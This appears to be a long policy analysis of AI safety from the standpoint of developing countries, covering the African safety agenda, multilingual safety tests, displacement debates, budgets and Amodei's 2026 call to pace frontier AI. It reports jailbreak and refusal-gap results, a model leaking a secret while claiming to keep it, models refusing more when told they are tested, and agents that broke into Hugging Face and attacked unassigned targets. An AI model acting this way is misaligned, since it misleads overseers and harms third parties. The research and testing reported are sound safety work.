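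Both findings are about AI in general or misuse of any size rather than frontier catastrophe specifically, and the works that the panel cites for them have little to do with such a catastrophe. The panel cites a multilingual dataset of stereotypes for the claim about misuse, and work on labour exploitation and environmental damage, on AI's water use and on the supply of minerals for the claim about structural vulnerability. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it doesn't estimate how the damage would be divided among countries.

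Orembo cites the panel's finding for nearly the opposite purpose, to argue that deployment risks deserve more attention. Her use of it is closer to the panel's evidence. Foreign software and weak institutions would also make a catastrophe worse, but that is an inference from the report rather than one of its results.

Two of the panel's other findings are more useful to supporters of the reply. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local kinds of misuse, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language. Most countries also lack the expertise to assess frontier models. But the panel counts many rich countries among them, which suggests the sharpest divide may be between the few states that host the leading developers and everyone else.

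Better evidence may take time. According to Orembo, Costa Rica's science minister told the Geneva dialogue that when a few countries hold most AI infrastructure, most of the evidence about AI's risks also comes from those countries. The panel also found that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Its first comprehensive report, due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), could compare how rich and poor countries would cope with the same attack or outbreak.

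### Shared danger and fair rules

Even if all four steps are sound, a common interest in prevention doesn't make the present rules fair. In 2021 every government wanted the pandemic to end, yet Canada reserved enough vaccine for its population several times over while health workers in poor countries waited for a first dose. Governments could likewise agree that an AI catastrophe must be prevented and still choose rules that put most of the burden on latecomers. The reply therefore doesn't answer the objections about access and consent. Bengio seems to accept the objection about consent, since he told the Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all".

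The reply also takes the size of the risk for granted. Most of the information about it comes from developers, who may exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful or play it down to avoid regulation. According to the United Nations panel, the companies largely design the methods others use to judge their models' safety, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. A finance minister in Lusaka can agree that a pandemic would be terrible for Zambia but have no way to check whether the chance that AI will cause one is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The difference matters because precaution also harms Zambia if it delays useful technology.

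Having the most to lose also doesn't mean that poor countries should have to pay. If each country contributed in proportion to the harm it avoided, poor countries might owe a large share of the cost of controlling a risk they did nothing to create. In most legal systems, responsibility starts instead with whoever creates the danger. Bengio wants AI developers to carry liability insurance, as he says companies in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do. Insurers would then charge the developers for the risk, and Zambia could support the rule without contributing anything.

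## The case for a safety agenda written in developing countries

Some researchers in developing countries reject the idea that safety and development are alternatives. They want more safety work, and they want people who live where AI systems are used to decide what it covers. They take catastrophic risk more seriously than officials who call it paranoia, but they don't defend the present agenda. They would say that if a Nigerian ministry buys a chatbot for its clinics, someone should be able to check it in Hausa first, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice won't improve people's health.

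### The African agenda

The fullest statement of this position comes from 25 researchers and practitioners, among them Cecil Abungu, who has also argued that poor countries should care about frontier AI. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, describe ten areas of risk under three headings, which they take from an international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio led:

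- **Malicious use:** threats to democracy and human rights, manipulation of public opinion, influence by foreign powers, military and terrorist uses, cybercrime, and abuse of women and girls
- **Malfunction:** unreliable systems, and bias
- **Systemic risks:** lost jobs, and environmental damage

Many of the examples concern governments and elections. Ugandan police said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that the government would use it against opponents. In Ghana, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts before a presidential election, until OpenAI banned its accounts.

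Segun and colleagues mention existential risk when they define AI safety but say little about it afterwards. A section with "loss of control" in its heading discusses armed drones, mercenaries, and militants who might hijack military systems, but not AI agents that escape their developers' control.

They don't rank the ten areas. Their action plan gives a better idea of their priorities:

1. Governments should base AI rules on human rights and involve affected communities in decisions.
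2. An African AI Safety Institute should test locally developed models, study risks in the region and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach people about AI and its dangers.
4. An early-warning system should detect AI-generated fakes and organised manipulation, with test sets for more than 25 African languages.
5. The African Union should hold an annual forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years. The forum would report on incidents and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of its members.

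The plan has no budget. It includes a separate monitoring system for disinformation but no specific measure for e-waste or water use, which take up several pages of the diagnosis.

African governments had done little of this work when Segun and colleagues wrote. An index of responsible AI found evidence of any activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it covered. Its data ends in November 2023, so the number has probably risen. Many governments have existing laws to build on, since 36 African countries had data protection laws and 39 had cybersecurity or cybercrime laws.

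The early-warning system is the riskiest proposal. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for inflammatory material and alert journalists, community groups and the authorities. But the same paper says many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition. Such leaders could use the alerts to find their critics, so the operator would need to be independent of the governments it serves.

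### Whether safety pays for itself

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that countries don't have to choose between safety and innovation, because innovation won't last without safety. This is a reply to ministers who put growth first and may still see a safety agenda as a cost. The paper defines safety broadly, from catastrophic misuse to bias and lost jobs, and suggests several ways in which spending on it could help an economy grow.

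The most convincing argument for such an agenda is that it prevents losses. Its proponents put the cost of the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica at about 2.4% of a year's GDP. That is probably too high, since losses would have had to continue for nearly eight weeks at the daily rate estimated by business groups to reach it. Even a quarter of that sum would pay for a great deal of security. The proponents' figure for Africa is less useful. They say cybercrime cost the continent 10% of its GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021, but Africa's GDP that year was about $2.7 trillion, so $4.12 billion was about 0.15% of it. The Costa Rican case also supports spending on ordinary computer security more than on AI safety.

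Attention to local conditions could also prevent expensive failures. Proponents cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power. An early study of the site might have saved the money. But the government abandoned the plant in 1986, after the fall of Ferdinand Marcos and the Chernobyl disaster, amid allegations of corruption and fears about safety, so it is hard to say how much of the loss better safety work would have prevented.

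The best-known example in this argument is M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service. Wiaterek and colleagues credit its success partly to strong security and institutional backing, which earned customers' trust. That is plausible, but Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007, years before it issued detailed rules for mobile payments, so a minister who puts growth first could cite M-PESA just as easily. Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in developing countries, which makes it doubtful that a lack of trust is holding back adoption there. High trust is a better reason to protect users, because they may follow bad advice from AI without checking it.

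They offer the least evidence for the claim that clear and stable rules attract foreign investors. India avoided a comprehensive AI law and still expected heavy investment in AI. Although this investment was only expected, the example suggests that investors care more about the size of a market than about clear rules. The last mechanism is political, in that countries that take part in international governance can protect their own interests. India's promotion of safeguards for digital identity and payment systems shows that a developing country can influence international rules, but not that this made India richer.

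*AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) makes a scholarly version of the argument. It even suggests that safety spending might bring "exponential" growth in extreme scenarios, but it has no data to support this. Its practical advice is better. It recommends that poor countries measure what others neglect, such as AI's effects on informal work and the safety of models in local languages, rather than copy existing safety research.

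Whether a safety measure saves money depends on its price and the value of what it protects. Suppose a ministry is about to spend $1 million on a clinic chatbot with a 10% chance of failing so badly that the money is wasted. A $50,000 test that reliably catches the fault in time would save $100,000 on average. For a $100,000 farming app with the same chance of failure, the test would save an average of only $10,000, less than it costs. But if ten such apps could share one test, each would pay $5,000 to save an average of $10,000. The best economic argument for a public institute is that it can build a Hausa test once and let every buyer use it.

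### Kenya, the Southern network and a regional institute

Kenya is the African country closest to having such an institute. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, where it joined the international network of safety institutes, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Thigo said the network would help members share knowledge and avoid fragmented rules, KBC reported in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

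Kenya's main technical work in the network has been helping to run a joint test of AI models in ten languages. The report on the test credits the Swahili section to "Kenya AISI". AISI usually stands for AI safety institute, but Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no African country had a dedicated one. The report explains that some participants were government-mandated offices rather than institutes. Orembo praises Kenya for joining the network and for letting companies try new AI applications under its communications regulator's supervision, but says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems itself.

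Researchers have also organised without waiting for governments. On 20 February 2026, at the New Delhi summit, groups from several regions launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The event's title had used the name "Global South AI Safety Research Network", so the word "safety" was dropped from this name too. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists the founders: Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps.

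Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own institutes soon. She thinks civil society groups can fill part of the gap because they see how people use AI systems. The network's five projects for its first year were tests in several languages, a classification of harms to women, advice for governments that buy AI, better evaluation methods (with a study of effects on jobs), and an assessment of health information tools. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a problem such an assessment might catch. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means "thrown away water", so a model could miss a medical emergency.

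In May the network announced a Global South AI Safety Report, to appear before the 2027 Geneva summit. Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate are its co-chairs. Digital Futures Lab's *Announcing the Global South AI Safety Report* (2026) describes what the report will study but gives no budget or staff numbers. So far the network has produced plans and a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue, and it is too early to judge its research. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, warned at the launch that several similar networks were starting at once and should coordinate.

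Orembo wants a regional institute for Africa that operates through the African Union. The continent's 54 countries have very different resources, and most could not staff an evaluation laboratory, so she would pool the few available experts. The Union's 2024 AI strategy already calls for an annual conference on AI safety and for common technical standards. But the Union belongs to its member governments, and an institute that depended on them might hesitate to test Uganda's police cameras.

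The institute would also need access to models. Companies voluntarily give existing institutes early access, but they have less reason to give it to a new body without a large market or a powerful government behind it. The institute could begin with open-weight models and products already on sale, which it can test without anyone's permission.

### A test in Hausa

Such an institute could check whether a model refuses a harmful request in Hausa as reliably as in English. Suppose a bank in Kano plans to offer customers a chatbot. Local staff know that criminals send traders fake messages about mobile-money payments, so they write one request for help recognising such a message and another for help writing one. A safe model should answer the first and refuse the second. Hausa speakers then reword both requests in everyday Hausa, and testers enter the Hausa and English versions several times.

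Scoring is hard because a model can fail to help a criminal just by misunderstanding the request. Suppose the chatbot refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and helps with 10. In Hausa it refuses 50, helps with 20 and answers the other 30 with nonsense. It helps with 20 of the 70 Hausa requests it understands, or about 29%, but a careless tester would count the nonsense answers as safe and call it 80% safe in Hausa. If the developer improves the model's Hausa and changes nothing else, the number of harmful answers could rise from 20 to about 29.

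These figures are invented, but researchers have found the same problem in real models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models with 400 requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and found that models often appeared safe because they had failed to engage with the request. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and Hamidouche, 2026) classifies such answers separately, as "deflection". Across seven African languages, models refused less often than in English, and least often when the harmful requests fitted an African setting. A test written for an American setting and then translated would therefore miss some of the danger.

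*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested guardrail models, which are filters that screen what users ask a chatbot. Its dataset has about 2,000 requests written for each of ten African languages, including Hausa and Swahili. Each scenario has two harmless and two harmful requests, and three native speakers labelled every request as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1% or less on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a filter catches with how often its labels are right. Since about half of the requests were harmful, random guessing would have scored about 50%.

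Azime and colleagues used an American model, Grok 3, to write the scenarios and requests, partly because other models refused to discuss sensitive subjects. They then translated the text with Google's software. Native speakers checked the results, but people in Kano might have thought of different frauds. The team also trained small filters on its own data. These performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger, so an institute with a modest budget could make similar ones.

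Institutes in rich countries have done some testing across languages. The joint test in which Kenya took part covered Swahili, Telugu and Farsi as well as languages such as French and Japanese. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which Singapore's institute led. The teams translated more than 6,000 requests covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. They put these to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and people who knew each language checked the answers.

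On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. No language scored more than about 10 to 15 percentage points below English. The models were weakest at resisting tricks, where only about half the answers in Swahili, Japanese and Korean were acceptable for at least one model. Kenya's reviewers saw a model output part of a secret along with a claim to be keeping it. Japan's institute found that tricks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, so weaker resistance to tricks outside English is a problem for rich countries too.

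The exercise was small, with mostly single runs and few reviewers, and both models are now old. It also shows how staffing affects which languages get tested. Vij and colleagues say the institutes had fluent speakers available for each language they tested, and Hausa and Hindi were not among them. More African and Indian staff would widen the choice, whether they worked in Nairobi or London.

A gap between English and other languages is not inevitable. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured how often four open-weight models refused harmful requests in Indian languages. The table shows the percentage they refused when they had cues that they were in ordinary use.

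| Model | English | Hindi | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9 | 79.9 | 74.9 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9 | 76.4 | 64.8 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9 | 78.9 | 59.8 | 64.3 |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 76.9 |

The models did about as well in Hindi as in English, but the two Qwen models did much worse in Tamil and Telugu. Sarvam-M, from an Indian company, varied least across languages, though one model isn't enough to show that local development is the reason. Every model also refused more often when told it was being tested. Qwen2.5's refusal rate in Tamil rose from 59.8% to 78.4%. An institute that makes its tests obvious may therefore overestimate how safely a model will behave with its users.

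The choice of model can matter as much as the language. *IndicSafe* (2026) put 6,000 requests in 12 South Asian languages to ten models and judged 18.7% of all answers unsafe, but 49.5% for a Qwen model. A ministry choosing between suppliers could use results like these immediately. Collections of known failures are less useful for that choice. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, supported by the mobile operators' association GSMA, contains 4,216 tests, a third of them in Swahili. It kept only requests that had already made a model fail, so it can help developers find faults but not measure how common they are.

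Language tests also serve the frontier agenda. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that people could exploit weaker safeguards in other languages to get help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Someone in London who speaks no Hausa could do this with a translation program. A model's technical help may be worse in Hausa, which would limit the danger, but Britain would still have its own reason to want models tested in Hausa.

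### When every harm counts as safety

A critic of the African agenda can accept all these tests and still object that it defines safety too broadly to direct anyone's effort. An institute with 20 staff and ten areas of risk would have two people for each. Two might have to follow call-centre jobs across a continent, while another two covered data centres' water use and the dumping of old computers. Labour ministries and environmental agencies already have these duties, and 11 African countries have an e-waste policy. Some of the examples barely involve AI, such as the Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter so that it could delete posts.

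A wide definition of safety also makes failure hard to notice. A government could run a school course on AI and report progress on safety without ever testing the software that decides who gets a welfare payment. Amir Banifatemi, an executive at the technology company Cognizant, complained at the Southern network's launch that safety has no clear definition and that companies face no penalty for being unsafe. These problems are related because a regulator can't fine a company for breaching a duty that nobody has specified.

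Defenders can reply that an agenda for a continent can be broader than the work of any one institute. Public health includes malaria, road accidents and clean water, yet a malaria laboratory still has a clear task. Bengio's report also covered jobs and the environment, so this breadth isn't peculiarly African. Researchers have also already made part of the agenda precise. Azime and colleagues, who include Samuel Segun, drew on it and on American companies' policies to define ten categories of harmful request. When a request fitted several, their reviewers had to choose the most obvious one.

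This reply works for testing but doesn't settle what to do first. Segun and colleagues could answer the criticism by ranking their risks. The institute they propose could start with work that needs technical skill, has no other agency responsible for it and is useful in several countries. Tests of medical and financial chatbots in Hausa and Swahili meet all three conditions. Work on e-waste meets only the condition of being useful in several countries, so the institute could leave it to the environmental agencies.

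## Does concern about catastrophe displace other concerns?

The development objection depends on the assumption that attention and money spent on catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to addressing current harms or to development. The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in June 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates extreme risks, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

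Concern about catastrophe could displace other concerns in public attention, on diplomatic agendas or in budgets, and each would need its own evidence. If it distracts the public, people who hear about catastrophic risk should care less about other problems than people who don't. If it displaces other items on diplomatic agendas, governments should weaken their commitments on present harms and development when they take up catastrophic risk, and strengthen them again when they drop it. If it takes money from work on present harms and development, some funder would have spent its AI safety money on that work had AI safety not existed.

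Two things can rise together without one causing the other, because a third may have caused both. Critics say, for example, that fear of extinction feeds investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the investment then made people worry about extinction.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI makes the public less concerned about its present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about harms AI already causes, a third read about its benefits, and a control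 group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once (the researchers had registered 69). A dash means the article gives no figure.

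| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them consistently less worried about present harms. The only sign of distraction came in Study 2, where readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. After the correction, that result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). Study 3, which was larger and partly meant to check the earlier results, found no such drop. Its participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

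All the participants lived in rich countries. Studies 1 and 3 recruited only Americans, and Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a similar experiment in a poorer country.

That leaves much untested. By 2024 Americans and Britons had been reading about biased algorithms for years, so five headlines were unlikely to change their minds. Someone in Lusaka whose first news about AI is a warning of extinction might react differently. The development objection is also as much about poverty and electricity as about AI's own harms. The surveys asked how important other social issues were, but the answers aren't in the article's main text.

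An experiment like this also can't show what editors leave out. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about a faulty welfare system, and readers who never see the second story can't be worried by it. Studies of news coverage are more useful for this. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to extract 47,731 descriptions of negative effects from about 16,000 articles, and sorted the effects into six categories. Existential risks came fifth, behind societal risks, risks to legal rights, harmful content and effects on people's thinking, in that order, and ahead of only environmental risks.

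The same three researchers compared news coverage of AI risks in six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common category overall. They took up a noticeably smaller share of the coverage in India and Israel than in South Africa, Australia, Britain and the United States, so the two developing countries in the sample, India and South Africa, differed on this measure. Both studies cover only English-language news, and the larger one includes no South American countries.

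Experts' worries are spread widely too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 risks, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8%, ahead of the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities, which safety institutes test for.

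At least one prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has changed his mind. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog essay, quotes him as writing after the experiments appeared that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He added that he had dropped the argument more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't what persuaded him.

Concern about AI catastrophe probably doesn't distract the public from other concerns in the United States and Britain. Elsewhere, there is little evidence that it does, and the news studies are weak evidence against this, but nobody has tested whether warnings about AI make people care less about poverty.

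### From opinion to policy

Governments could neglect present harms even if the public still worries about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the Zurich experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open whether there is such an effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms harder to see.

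*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, describes how concern about catastrophe might displace other concerns. It criticizes longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. Even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any harm to people alive today. An official who reasons this way will never give priority to a present harm. The paper concludes that work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms could help each other in theory, but can't while this method of calculation prevails.

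The argument holds for anyone who reasons that way, but a government can worry about engineered pandemics for the sake of its living citizens. In the example, the group also has to show that such reasoning shaped policy. It points out that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded a fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI.

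That is evidence of access, but not that concern about catastrophe displaced concern about present harms. The senators went on to hold nine forums, of which one was about doomsday scenarios and others were about jobs, elections and privacy. Narayanan also doubts this kind of displacement. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order, which gave campaigners on both catastrophic risk and present harms some of what they wanted, although the two groups were mostly unwilling to work together.

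### What two declarations commit governments to

American politics is a poor guide to diplomacy, because a summit has limited time and produces a single text. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations allow a rough comparison, since catastrophic risk was central to the Bletchley text and absent from the New Delhi one. The table draws on the UK government's official text of the Bletchley declaration and on the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

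| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Governments resolve to support a research network on frontier safety. They plan shared evidence, safety tests and national policies. | Nothing specific. Endorsers say that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. |
| Present harms | Governments affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing bias, privacy, human rights and related issues, but start nothing new. | No mention of harm, bias, privacy or rights. Endorsers note voluntary principles on retraining workers and on efficient use of energy. |
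| Development | Governments welcome policies that could help developing countries build capacity, but start nothing new. | Endorsers note voluntary schemes for access to AI resources, copying successful uses, scientific research and skills. |

Neither text contains a funding commitment or a deadline for results. But the governments at Bletchley used firmer verbs for frontier risk than for any other issue, and the network of safety institutes followed within about a year.

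The British organisers defended this as a division of labour, saying that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth was about AI's effects on society. The defence is reasonable for Europe, where the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 with duties for companies that use AI in hiring and lending. It is much weaker for a country without a working data protection authority, because nobody there was dealing with the problems the summit left to others.

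When the endorsers in New Delhi dropped catastrophic risk from their text, development gained attention, but present harms lost even the acknowledgement they had received at Bletchley. If catastrophic risk had been keeping both subjects out, both should have benefited. Something else must have pushed present harms out of the New Delhi text, or at least kept them from returning.

India would probably have put development first whatever had happened at Bletchley, so the greater attention to development is only weak evidence that concern about catastrophic risk had been displacing it.

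### African policy documents

African governments' own documents are a useful check, because no summit host chose their subjects. As well as the national strategies, Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They read every document in full and graded it by hand, because the collection was too small and varied for automated text analysis. They graded the strategies on general tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and amount of institutional detail.

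They sorted the speakers into three groups:

- **Development Champions**, who present AI mainly as a source of growth: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda and Zambia
- **Strategic Balancers**, who combine ambition with real attention to risk: Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **Governance Advocates**, who put more weight on ethics and regulation: Kenya, Morocco, South Africa and the African Union

In the speeches and statements, emphasis on development was high for every country except Morocco, where it was medium. Attention to safety was low in four of the ten countries and high only in Morocco.

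Iluobe and Selvan also separate "proximate" safety, which covers disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" safety, which covers concentrated power, weakened democratic oversight and advanced AI that pursues goals of its own. Almost everything the governments wrote about safety concerned proximate risks, and none of them gave structural risks much attention. Their coverage of proximate risks was itself uneven and, in the researchers' judgement, comparatively shallow.

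Concern about catastrophic risk can hardly have displaced present harms from AI strategies that barely mention catastrophe. When a strategy neglects biased lending or police cameras, the more likely reason is the one Iluobe and Selvan give, a "catch-up imperative" that leads governments to see AI as an opportunity first and a danger second. They argue that such a government may come to regard regulation as an obstacle.

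The grades deserve some caution. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, yet the discussion of the results lists Ethiopia among the countries that focus much more heavily on adoption. The collection includes only statements in which AI was the main subject. It has no documents from before 2023, so it can't show whether priorities changed after Bletchley. It also can't show what happened to African proposals in forums that other countries ran.

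### Whether safety was the concern that lost out

Some critics now think that safety concerns are themselves being displaced. Alanoca and Okolo describe the Paris and New Delhi summits as a clear move away from governance and safety, towards innovation and national AI champions. In their account, this shift did not help the people who had complained about Bletchley. Sessions on solidarity and AI's impact on society had never been central to the summits, and by New Delhi they seemed to have been "fully sidelined". A panel on who was missing from the summit got the last slot on the last day, in a distant room.

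They also observe that researchers on AI ethics and AI safety, whose concerns were supposed to be competing for space, now both meet at events outside the official programme.

The Indian government did promote responsible use of AI. *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in the government magazine New India Samachar, reports that 250,946 people took a "Responsible AI Pledge" within 24 hours, setting a Guinness World Record. But a pledge by members of the public places no obligations on lenders or developers.

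The EU's decision to delay its rules for high-risk uses of AI is stronger evidence, because those rules deal mainly with present harms. The EU delayed them to make compliance easier for business, and the case for delay did not depend on the claim that engineered pandemics mattered more than fair hiring.

The essay that quotes Narayanan makes a different accusation, that concern about bias and other present harms has damaged work on catastrophe. It argues that these issues made "safety" a hated word in the Trump administration, whose officials then stopped listening to warnings about extinction. The essay offers no data to support this impression of Washington politics, but it does suggest how a government can reject both concerns at once when both are called "safety".

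Since then, catastrophic risk has returned to the diplomatic agenda, most visibly at the Security Council in September 2026. Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo raised unequal access to technology at the same meeting, so development was still under discussion.

Catastrophic risk probably did take time from other subjects on the diplomatic agenda at Bletchley, where the host had designed the meeting around it. Present harms fared worse in New Delhi, which concern about catastrophe doesn't explain. Commercial and national ambitions are a better explanation, and they pushed out catastrophic risk as well. A diplomat who wants action on biased lending therefore has more reason to worry about a summit on investment than one on safety.

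### Budgets

Loi and colleagues say that long-term risk receives "outsized resources", citing, for example, the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to research on making AI systems act as people intend. That is a large sum for a research field, but small compared with what companies spend. The table compares it with other amounts, though they cover different periods, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

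| Money | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Foreign aid from the main donor governments, 2024 | $210 billion |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 2024 | over $200 billion |
| First pledges to Current AI, a public-interest partnership launched at the Paris summit | $400 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research | $336 million |
| Britain's initial funding for the taskforce that became its safety institute, 2023 | $125 million |
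| AI for Development, a programme for Africa that Britain and its partners announced at Bletchley | $100 million |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | up to $10 million |

The companies' capital spending was more than a thousand times as large as Britain's initial funding for its institute, though it includes some warehouses and offices as well as data centres. It has risen steeply since 2024. Public funding for frontier safety is roughly the same size as public funding for AI in poor countries, and both are tiny compared with what the companies spend. Britain announced its African programme at the summit that critics accuse of ignoring development.

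Whether the safety money would otherwise have gone to development depends on who provided it. Britain's £100 million came from its science and technology budget. Giving all of it to foreign aid would have raised one year's aid by about 0.7%. Defence has displaced far more British development spending than that. In February 2025 the government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. The cut is roughly £6 billion a year, 60 times the institute's initial funding.

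Money that a company spends on safety is even less likely to have otherwise gone to poor countries. If OpenAI closed its safety teams, it would probably spend the savings on chips or on engineers to build the next model.

Private donors are the most plausible case of displacement. Open Philanthropy has also given large sums to health charities in poor countries, so some of its AI safety money could have bought mosquito nets. Its directors have to choose between the two, and someone who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is very small has good reason to object to their choice. Displacement may also happen within AI research, where Loi and his colleagues complain that work on existential risk takes money from studies of emotional manipulation. But on the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for public-interest AI work, including the protection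 of rights.

Development money sometimes pays for safety work directly. British and Canadian development funds supported the African safety agenda by Segun and colleagues, according to the reference Iluobe and Selvan give for it. Most of that agenda concerns the present harms that critics want funders to take more seriously, though a strict critic could still call the funding displacement, since the same grant might have trained nurses.

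The budget evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that governments have paid for AI safety at the expense of poor countries. It does not rule out that particular donors have done so, or that AI safety draws skilled people away from other work. In many countries, skilled people are scarcer than money. If one of the few Zambian engineers able to test a language model takes a fellowship to study loss of control over AI, the health ministry may have nobody to check its chatbot, even if the fellowship's budget is small.

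## What slowing frontier AI would cost poor countries

Safety work can harm a poor country without taking any money from it, if it delays technology that would have made people there healthier or richer. This became a practical question in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies backed a call to slow down.

### What the companies proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, which could outrun people's ability to control them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody gave them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps:

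1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance.

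Amodei set no length for the slowdown, but he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He wrote that this could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well, and that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

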